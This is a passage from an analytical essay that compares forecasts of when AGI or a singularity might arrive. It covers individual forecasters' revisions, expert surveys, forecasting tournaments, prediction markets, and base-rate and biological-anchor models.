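| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

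Kokotajlo moved to a short timeline early. In November 2020 he gave a 50% probability to a point of no return by 2030. By the end of 2022, when he was working at OpenAI, his median was 2027, and it stayed there for two years.

Lifland moved toward the same dates gradually. In 2021 he was deliberately cautious because he suspected that people who go into AI safety are selected for expecting AI soon. A year later he cut about ten years from his median, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on MATH and MMLU, two standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. By January 2024 his median was 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks GPT-4 and an earlier revision by Cotra played a part. He moved to 2035 in the middle of that year, and recalls doing so because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. In December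 2024 he moved to 2032, after early versions of the model behind *AI 2027* gave earlier dates than he had expected and AI systems did better than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. He moved to 2031 in April 2025, when the model gave 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder. He set his own median for that milestone at 2030, since the model might be wrong, and added a year to reach AGI.

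Both men then moved their estimates later during 2025. Kokotajlo had already moved his from 2027 to 2028 in February, persuaded by an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. The argument starts from the date when AI will master the existing benchmarks and adds time for everything the benchmarks leave out. He suspected that his intuitions had also been shaped by a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In August he talked to Greenblatt and moved his estimate to the end of 2029. By November he attributed his later estimate to the world moving somewhat more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland moved his estimate to 2033 in July, after his team corrected errors in its forecasting model and evidence appeared that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved it to 2035 in November because of early results from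 a new forecasting model.

These delays came mostly from changes in forecasters' expectations and forecasting models in 2025, not from a slowdown in AI. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked at METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI completes half the time. It was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and around 210 over the longer run. But Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was possible, with AI perhaps managing eight-hour tasks by August 2025, and that had not happened. Wiblin makes a similar point in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, using an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from 40 benchmarks. Progress on the index sped up in September 2024 and kept the new pace.

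Kokotajlo and Lifland began moving their forecasts earlier again in the spring of 2026. METR had revised its measurements and new systems had kept to the fast trend, so both cut their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he relaxed his standard for an Automated Coder. He had assumed that it would need to complete three-year tasks 80 percent of the time, and now thought one-year tasks would be enough. His median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030.

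They changed their dates only slightly in August, but in November the METR report led both to forecast a SAR in 2027. Lifland gives at least a 35 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028, which is startling because his median for it was 2035 at the start of the year.

### Definition, evidence and judgment

Some of the disagreement is only about how to define the event, and Alexander's forecasts show how much that choice matters even for one person. He expects that once AI can do most knowledge work, it will take another four years, at the median, to surpass the top human geniuses in most fields. He gives only even odds that AI will actually be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of that same point.

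Evidence explains much of the change in forecasts over time. Greenblatt's and Alexander's numbers predate the METR report, so they don't show scepticism about its findings. Evidence explains less of the spread among people who spoke afterwards, since they could all have read the report. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, shows how the same document can support different forecasts. He had written an explanation of the report that largely agreed with it, then grew uneasy about the conclusions others were drawing from it. He points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which leaves open how easily a SAR would lead to TED-AI. The report therefore gives people who already doubted that step no reason to change their minds.

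Erdil's difference with Kokotajlo is of this kind. Erdil says belief in the software-only singularity is the main thing dividing him from both Kokotajlo and Christiano, and he thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence. Patel had the impression that Erdil and Kokotajlo were not very far apart, since even 20 percent would justify urgent planning. That is a reasonable point about policy, but it understates how much evidence it would take to close the gap. A probability of 50 percent is odds of one to one, 20 percent is one to four, and 10 percent is one to nine. To bring Erdil to even odds, an observation would have to be four to nine times as likely in a world heading for the feedback loop as in one that is not.

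The clearest example of a difference in judgment is within the AI Futures Project. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead each forecast the same milestone with the same model, assuming that nothing would slow development.

| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
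| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They nearly agree about how soon it could happen but differ widely about how late, with Kokotajlo and Lifland forty years apart. Much of this difference comes from how far each man trusts the model. Kokotajlo became more confident because he got similar dates when he calibrated it in three ways, using time horizons, company revenue and the speed-up that programmers get from AI. Lifland stretched his forecast to allow for possible errors and gaps in the model, as he had at the start of the year. Halstead thought the model's 70 percent probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and cut it to 60 percent.

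Lifland's and Halstead's caution seems wiser. Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its members might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing beliefs. Still, three months later the news fit Kokotajlo's dates better.

### How independent the forecasters are

These forecasters say openly that they read one another's drafts and sometimes defer to one another. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and to Lifland over Kokotajlo. He tends to agree with Lifland in conversation, and he cannot fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that scarce computing power will not hold back better algorithms. Alexander's median for AGI in June was 2034, and Lifland's median for TED-AI after the April update was about mid-2033. Counting these as two opinions would be close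 to counting Lifland's twice. Earlier, when *AI 2027* came out, *Introducing AI 2027* put Alexander among the team members whose medians were later than Kokotajlo's, in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The other links are looser. Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, worked with Patel on significant parts of the essay that announced his new date. Greenblatt thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion on a November 2025 post, in which Redwood Research put the chance of the powerful AI that Anthropic was predicting for early 2027 at about 6 percent. A year later Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Even people who make their own forecasts seem to use Kokotajlo and Lifland as reference points. One forecaster who discussed *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* online first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's,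 then checked their own numbers and found them close to Lifland's.

Deference to colleagues helped push one of Kokotajlo's estimates back by half a year. His simplest method for dating an Automated Coder uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's work. In August he put programmers' uplift at 2 and assumed that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20. The method takes uplift minus one, which has to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.25 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower. The method gives May 2028 at 5 months per doubling and November 2027 at 3.6.

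That may well have been sensible, since staff who report on their own productivity probably overstate how much the tools help. Deference can improve each forecast but make the set of forecasts less informative. If *n* forecasters are equally reliable and every pair of them has errors with correlation *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, eight people are equivalent to about 1.8 independent forecasters. Adding more people from the same circle would barely help, because at that correlation the equivalent number can never exceed two.

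Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and 4 years apart in January 2026. They may have converged because both carefully followed good evidence, or because they started working together. Their own explanations include benchmark results as well as the influence of other people. Lifland recalls the people he spent time with in 2024, and Kokotajlo cites a conversation with Greenblatt in 2025. We can't determine from this history how much the evidence and the personal influence each contributed.

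Many of the November revisions also share a weakness, which is that they rely on the same METR report. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true pace at Anthropic were anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Most of the evidence it found most informative is redacted, so forecasters outside the company cannot check it. If METR's central estimate is too high, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Patel will all have moved too far, despite agreeing with one another in November.

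Disagreement within the circle is therefore more informative than agreement. Erdil heard Kokotajlo's case in person and stayed at 10 to 20 percent, and Mowshowitz accepted the direction of the AI Futures Project's revision but did not go as far as its conclusion. Neither is representative of informed opinion, though, since Erdil works at an AI company and Mowshowitz has written about the dangers of AI for years. People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to spend their careers thinking about it, a bias that Lifland worried about in 2021 and that applies to most of the people in the table. He later judged that he had corrected for it too much, but the bias remains.

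## Surveys, expert panels and prediction markets

The forecasters discussed so far are a small group, and many of them read one another's drafts. Surveys and forecasting tournaments usually produce later dates. They include hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom have no particular stake in AI arriving soon. In February 2026, a typical leader in AI safety thought AGI had about a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033. That spring, a typical expert on a broader panel gave answers that implied only about a 20 percent chance by 2039.

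Differences in definition explain some of this gap, but who was asked seems to matter more. Hardly any of these studies asked about a singularity, and the few that asked about something similar mostly got lower estimates than Christiano's.

### AI researchers and the 69-year gap

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the third round, held in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT came out. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

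To avoid hearing only from enthusiasts, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 authors, paid people to take part, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 15 percent responded. Such a low response rate could have biased the results considerably, but the organisers' checks found little sign of this. Only a tenth of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia replied less often than others and expected human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample might have given slightly earlier dates.

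*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the two medians mentioned earlier, 2047 and 2116, came from separate, randomly assigned groups of participants. One group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other estimated when "full automation of labour" would arrive, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

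The respondents put full automation much later than high-level machine intelligence, and this order is even odder than the size of the gap. A job is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and full automation should become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both questions. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the second group simply contained more sceptics, which leaves the wording of the questions as the remaining explanation.

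Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would justify a later date, but the survey asked only whether automation would be feasible. Some respondents may also have mistakenly counted deployment. Others may have treated "every task" as an abstraction, but taken "every occupation" as a prompt to picture particular workers and look for the one who would be hardest to replace. We can't tell from the survey how much each of these contributed.

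AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats the two questions as measuring roughly the same thing and combines the answers. The combined forecast gives a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Combining the answers lowers the probability for the late 2040s from about one half to one fifth. The author is only moderately confident in this approach, but very confident that surveys should report the range of responses, because individual researchers disagree so much.

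The question's wording matters just as much for 2030 and 2040, the years in Christiano's forecast. Researchers who saw the question about tasks gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, assuming that science continues undisrupted. A straight line between those points passes through 16 percent in 2030 and 36 percent in 2040, close to his 15 and 40 percent. The match is a coincidence, because he was forecasting an economic upheaval that might follow from the machine capabilities they were asked about. A line based on answers to the question about occupations would be much lower.

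The forecasts also shift abruptly. The median year for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the first survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, fourteen months later, it fell to 2047, and the median for full automation fell from 2164 to 2116. The questions had hardly changed, so the respondents were probably reacting to ChatGPT and the systems that followed it. Surveys this large are slow to reflect such reactions. AI Impacts ran its next round in December 2024 but did not release it until September 2026.

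### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions, were much more doubtful about early dates. In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They worked in teams and could win prizes for accuracy and good arguments. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release.

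The organisers avoided having to define AGI by asking when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that it existed. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, lists the median answers:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% |

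These medians come from about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts, far fewer than the full 169 people, and only five of the experts specialised in AI. During the tournament, the spread of answers fell by 42 percent among superforecasters but roughly tripled among those five specialists, so the 9 percent figure deserves very little weight.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting how other forecasters will answer. This gives participants a reason to think carefully but also to stay near the expected consensus, so the superforecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

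Participants also estimated when a system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 13 percent chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as profoundly as that would. They evidently thought a system could pass all four tests and still be far from replacing workers.

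The teams' reasons for later dates included diminishing returns, a shortage of training data and the poor record of past AI predictions. One suggestion was that we may be living in a simulation where AGI cannot be built. The 1 percent estimate for 2030 is now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the estimate does not show that superforecasters are generally worse than experts.

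### The LEAP panel

The institute now runs a monthly survey, which it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP. It questions computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry and policy researchers, and separately superforecasters and members of the public. Because the institute asks the same people repeatedly, it can see who has changed their mind, which AI Impacts cannot do with a fresh sample each time.

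LEAP asked its panelists about AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks that person does, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panelists forecast whether more than half of LEAP's members would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed.

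The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel will agree this century that AGI has arrived. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8, to account for the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees this century, gives about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. That puts the even-odds date around 2057. These figures are approximate because the published medians may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a conditional median of 2047, so they no longer expect AGI later than the experts do.

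Asking what a majority of the panel will agree on avoids leaving the verdict to one philosopher, but it adds its own delay. A system inside a company would not count until it was on sale, and panelists might argue about it for years after that. The survey wave also closed six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so it did not record the panel's reaction to that report. The experts expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

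LEAP's best-known estimate is older and harder to interpret. In November 2025, *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The average expert reportedly gave 28 percent to a slow scenario, which leaves about half for a moderate one.

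The panelists had not given probabilities for those scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress". Suppose one expert is certain that AI will end up between the moderate and rapid descriptions, and expects 23 percent of colleagues to pick the rapid one. Another sees a 23 percent chance that everything in the rapid description comes true and everyone picks it, and expects nobody to pick it otherwise. Both would answer 23 percent, although the first gives the full rapid description no chance of coming true.

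The institute accepted the criticism and reworded its report. It now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match, and that panelists could choose it even if only some of its claims came true. If AI did everything in the description, nearly all panelists would presumably choose the rapid scenario, so 23 percent is roughly an upper limit on the average expert's probability that all of it will happen. The critic also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. An expert who expected less had no suitable option and could only predict votes for "slow".

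### AI safety leaders

The earliest dates come from the people most worried about AI. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed the people due to attend. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

All 59 respondents gave a year by which they thought AGI had a 50 percent chance of existing. The median was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. An optional question asked for the 25 percent date, and the median of its 48 answers was 2030. These figures imply a minimum for the group's average probability of AGI by 2030. About 22 percent of respondents gave it at least a 50 percent chance by then, and about half of those who answered the optional question gave it at least 25 percent. If those 48 are representative of all 59, about 28 percent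 of the group gave it between 25 and 50 percent. The average is then at least 0.22 × 50 + 0.28 × 25, or 18 percent, even if everyone else thought it impossible.

The survey defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, and told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption. This is very close to AI Impacts' full automation of labour, except that AI can still be unable to do up to a tenth of jobs. The two surveys' medians are 83 years apart. That last tenth might explain much of the gap, since it could include the jobs that AI researchers found hardest to imagine automating. AI had also improved a great deal between the two surveys.

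The safety leaders gave later dates because their question included physical work. One expected robots to be the limiting factor and said their answer would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only computer jobs. LEAP's definition excludes physical work, yet its experts gave much later dates two months afterwards. Its requirements about cost, commercial release and general agreement may add a few years, but hardly enough to move a 25 percent date from 2030 to the 2040s.

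Selection is a better explanation. One critic complained that the summit's organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of views, gave them memos by prominent members of the same community, and then polled them. One organiser conceded that an event about existential risk selects for certain views, but thought many people had answered before they read the memos. For timelines, the bias Lifland worried about in 2021 probably matters more, because it affects who goes into AI safety years before anyone is invited to a summit.

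AI researchers are similarly divided. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company staff may know more because they see systems before release, or people who believe in explosive growth may be more likely to work at these companies. Interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations. However, 20 of the 25 interviewees ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so the academics were not simply dismissive.

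### Metaculus and prediction markets

Users of forecasting websites are self-selected, but they can update their forecasts daily. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, with no money at stake. It has asked when "weak" and "strong" AGI will arrive, each defined by a list of tests that a system must pass. When the 2022 tournament closed, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI. The tournament's four tests were harder than the weak list but easier than the strong one, yet the superforecasters' median of 2060 was twenty years later than the Metaculus median for strong AGI. Some tournament participants had argued that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI.

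Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that Metaculus forecasts based on such tests had since moved from about fifty years away to about five years away as of 2025, or roughly 2030, even when the tests included robotics. They also put prediction markets' central estimates for AGI in the 2030s.

Forecasters with good records can still disagree widely about AGI. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team of successful competitive forecasters, gave AGI a 31 percent chance by 2030 and 63 percent by 2050. Three months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given 1 percent and 20.5 percent. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, and the groups were forecasting different events. Samotsvety's definition required an AI to pass a Turing test against a very capable person who could consult experts. These differences alone probably don't explain the thirtyfold gap for 2030.

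Fixed tests make a question easier to settle, but passing them may not coincide with the event people care about. A system might transform the economy before anyone has tested how quickly it learns an Atari game, or pass every test and change very little. These questions also generally require a public demonstration, so a company could have AGI internally for months before the forecast resolved.

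In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. If a contract paying $1 costs 15 cents, traders are treating the event as about 15 percent likely, but this reading becomes unreliable for distant dates. A trader who thinks a 3-cent contract is worthless may not want to bet against it, because that means tying up 97 cents for ten years to earn 3, so the price can stay too high. The price can also stay too low, because a trader who expects a singularity may have little reason to buy. By the time the contract pays, money may be worth much less to its owner, or there may be nobody left to collect.

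### Questions closer to a singularity

Four questions came closer to runaway change than the usual ones about AGI:

| Question | Who answered | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will world output grow by more than 15% in any year by 2100? | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.75% |
| The same | All experts, 2022 | 19% |
| Will the next few years squeeze six years of AI progress into two? | AI forecasting experts | 20% |
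| The same | Superforecasters | 8% |
| Will AI's impact by 2040 be comparable to that of agriculture? | LEAP experts, 2026 | 24% |
| Will it be comparable to the rise of humans? | LEAP experts, 2026 | 11% |

The growth question is the fairest comparison with Christiano's 2022 guess, because he made the guess in the month the tournament began. The superforecasters were considering growth of 15 percent a year, which doubles output in five years and is considerably milder than his doubling in one or two. Their question also allowed sixty more years for it to happen. A difference in definition therefore can't explain why they gave it less than 3 percent, while he gave his faster growth 40 percent by 2040.

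The experts' forecasts are harder to use because their answers to two related questions conflict. In the follow-up survey, the organisers asked about the same growth threshold twice, once as growth by 2100 and once as "transformative AI" by 2070. The second probability should not be higher, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Yet the median expert gave 10 percent to the first and 16 percent to the second, and the 23 AI experts gave 5 and 15 percent. The superforecasters made the same error by a smaller margin, with 3 and 3.8 percent. Mentioning AI seems to have made fast growth feel more plausible, and Hadshar concludes that the forecasters' views appear inconsistent.

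The question about six years of progress in two comes from a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It concerned a tripling of the pace from 2018 to 2024, which would be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. Forecasters raised their estimates of a tripling only to 18 percent for scenarios in which AI beats human researchers on month-long projects. Christiano and Kokotajlo would expect such systems to speed up research enormously. The forecasters apparently doubted this, and the same doubt separates Erdil from Kokotajlo.

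The last question used the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. For 2040, the LEAP experts gave these two levels an average total probability of about 35 percent, and superforecasters gave them 31.5 percent. A singularity would presumably belong at one of the two levels, so its probability by 2040 is at most that high in each group's view. It is probably well below that, since AI could eventually matter as much as agriculture without making the economy double every year or two. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose by 0.2 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, and three quarters of participants moved by no more than one level.

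Forecasts of economic growth are far more moderate. In results published in March 2026, academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public all expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but the median person in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, a rate at which it doubles in 28 years. These medians are compatible with a serious chance of a singularity, because someone who sees a 20 percent chance of explosive growth and an 80 percent chance of ordinary growth would still give a median close to 2.5 percent.

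## Estimates from base rates, brain comparisons and chains of required steps

Surveys rarely show how people reached their estimates. Between 2020 and 2023, before anyone had good measurements of how fast AI was approaching human ability at real work, a few researchers tried to derive a date or a probability step by step. One started from how long ambitious research projects usually take and arrived at 8 percent by 2036. Another started from the amount of computation in a human brain and arrived at 50 percent by 2052. A pair of researchers started from a list of everything that would have to go right and arrived at 0.4 percent by 2043. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about the risks of advanced AI, produced the first two estimates, and the third was an entry in the funder's essay competition.

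### Base rates

A base rate is how often an event happens among comparable cases. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since learned only how much effort people have put into AI and that AGI has not arrived. He asked how likely this person should think AGI is by 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

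The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for such cases gives the next attempt a 1 / (*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures and no successes. If each year counts as one attempt, AGI has a 20 percent chance of being developed between 2020 and 2036. But the same rule would have given it a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten, and ambitious projects rarely succeed that fast. Davidson replaced the 50 percent with a much smaller "first-trial probability", using 1 in 300 as his central choice.

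This is like starting with a record of 300 imaginary attempts, of which one succeeded. Every real failure lengthens the record by one, so after *n* failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1 / (300 + *n*). The chance of failing next year is (299 + *n*) / (300 + *n*), and the chance of failing again the year after is (300 + *n*) / (301 + *n*). When we multiply these fractions over *m* years, each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving (299 + *n*) / (299 + *n* + *m*). Subtracting that from one gives the chance of success within *m* years:

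*m* / (299 + *n* + *m*)

Counting each year from 1956 to 2026 as a failure gives 71 failures. The chance of AGI is then 4 / 374, or 1.1 percent, by the end of 2030, and 14 / 384, or 3.6 percent, by the end of 2040. Davidson's method counts one fewer failure, which changes these results by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. These failures have lowered the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 371, so the estimates are low almost entirely because the first-trial probability is low.

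To choose that probability, Davidson tried four reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to AGI to learn from. The table shows the results of applying his rule, with 71 failures, to the values he drew from these classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build: optimistic reading | 1/50 | 3.2% | 10.4% |
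| The same: cautious reading | 1/300 | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| The same: lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Transformative technologies that research fields were pursuing in 2020 | At most 1/100 | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 1.6% | 5.5% |

Davidson thought the ambitious technologies were the most informative class. He listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because people remember successes better than failures, his cautious reading gives only a 25 percent chance of developing AGI in the first century of effort. The class of technologies under development in 2020 serves as a check. If researchers are pursuing ten transformative technologies and the method implies that several will arrive every decade, the first-trial probability is too high.

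He considered the conjectures the least informative class, although they have the best data. AI Impacts had found that an unsolved conjecture had roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. That rate comes from a time when people did all the work. The AI-produced results of autumn 2026 show that a base rate can suddenly stop applying when the process behind it changes.

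Reasonable choices of reference class thus change the 2040 estimate about twentyfold, and the method cannot show which choice is right. The starting date matters much less. If the count begins in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rises only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. If it begins in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate work since then, the estimate falls to about 3 percent. That figure gives ancient years less weight because technology advanced very slowly then; without this adjustment, the estimate would be 0.2 percent.

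The definition of a trial matters more. A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI. He based his first-trial probability on a normal pace of 4.3 percent a year, the long-run growth of American research, and estimated from published papers that AI research was growing by about 11 percent. Each calendar year then counts as about two and a half normal ones. That multiplies the past failures as well as the future chances, so the estimate for 2036 only about doubles, from 4 to 8 percent. With 71 years of failure, the same method gives about 2 percent by the end of 2030 and 7 percent by the end of 2040.

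Davidson also counted increases in the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system, which gave his highest central estimate, 15 percent by 2036. In his cautious scenario, the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million on hardware a hundred times cheaper than in 2020, and would use about 2,200 times the computation that went into GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), cites Epoch AI data showing that training computation grew 3.6 times a year. At that rate, developers would have reached the 2036 figure in 2026. Many of the trials that Davidson expected over sixteen years have therefore taken place in six without producing AGI. Under this version of the rule, that is a mild reason for doubt, but many more trials could also take place in the next few years.

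Davidson combined the three ways of counting, with a 10 percent initial weight on AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the combined probability as about 6 percent before 2030, 11 percent before 2050 and 20 percent before 2100. More than half of the probability up to 2050 falls before 2030, because Davidson expected research effort and computation to grow unusually fast in the 2020s.

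A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless, arguing that there was no clear "first trial" at building AGI to which one could sensibly assign a probability. Davidson had partly answered this objection by testing models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of success more realistically starts near zero, rises and then slowly falls. After about fifty years, though, their estimates were within a factor of two of those from his simple rule. The objection is stronger against the choice of 1 in 300, which rests on analogies that Davidson himself considered fairly weak.

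A larger problem is that the method ignores what AI can already do, such as whether it can write a paragraph or do a day's programming. Davidson warned in 2021 that this omission made the method's short-range estimates too high, because the best AI systems were still far from AGI. By late 2026 the same omission makes them too low.

Base rates are still useful because they show how strong the other evidence has to be. To raise the 1.1 percent for 2030 to 15 percent, the evidence would have to be about 16 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't. Raising it to 50 percent would take a factor of about 92. Several years of measured progress could justify a factor of 16, but a factor of 92 is much harder to justify with measurements that mostly concern software.

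### Brain comparisons

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used much more information about AI. She asked when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, she defined this as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then grow by about 32 percent a year, doubling every two and a half years, which is only slightly milder than Christiano's singularity. But she estimated when a system that could have this effect would be trained, and the growth would come later.

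Cotra began with the amount of computation that training would take using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she took several guesses from biology and gave each a weight. One possible low anchor is the computation a human brain does as a person grows up, which Davidson put at roughly 10²⁴ operations over thirty years. The high anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems have ever done, from the "earliest animals with neurons" (*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*) to modern humans. Cotra put that at about 10⁴¹ operations.

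Estimates for training an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain fell between these extremes. They depend heavily on how long the system must act before it gets feedback. If each round of feedback takes a thousand seconds instead of one, and the number of rounds stays the same, training takes a thousand times as much computation. Christiano had the same worry in 2023 about training AI to do month-long jobs.

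Better algorithms reduce the computation needed. Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that matching a well-known 2012 system took 44 times less computation by 2019. The requirement had halved about every 16 months. She expected slower progress towards transformative AI, since researchers can't directly practise on a system that nobody has built, and assumed the requirement would halve about every two and a half years.

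She then estimated how much computation a developer could buy. She started from 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2020, assumed that this would double every two and a half years, and combined it with a forecast of the most anyone would spend on one training run. At the 2020 price, a billion dollars would buy 10²⁶ operations. The chance that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the share of the distribution of requirements that lies below what a developer could buy that year. Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* gives the results as 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

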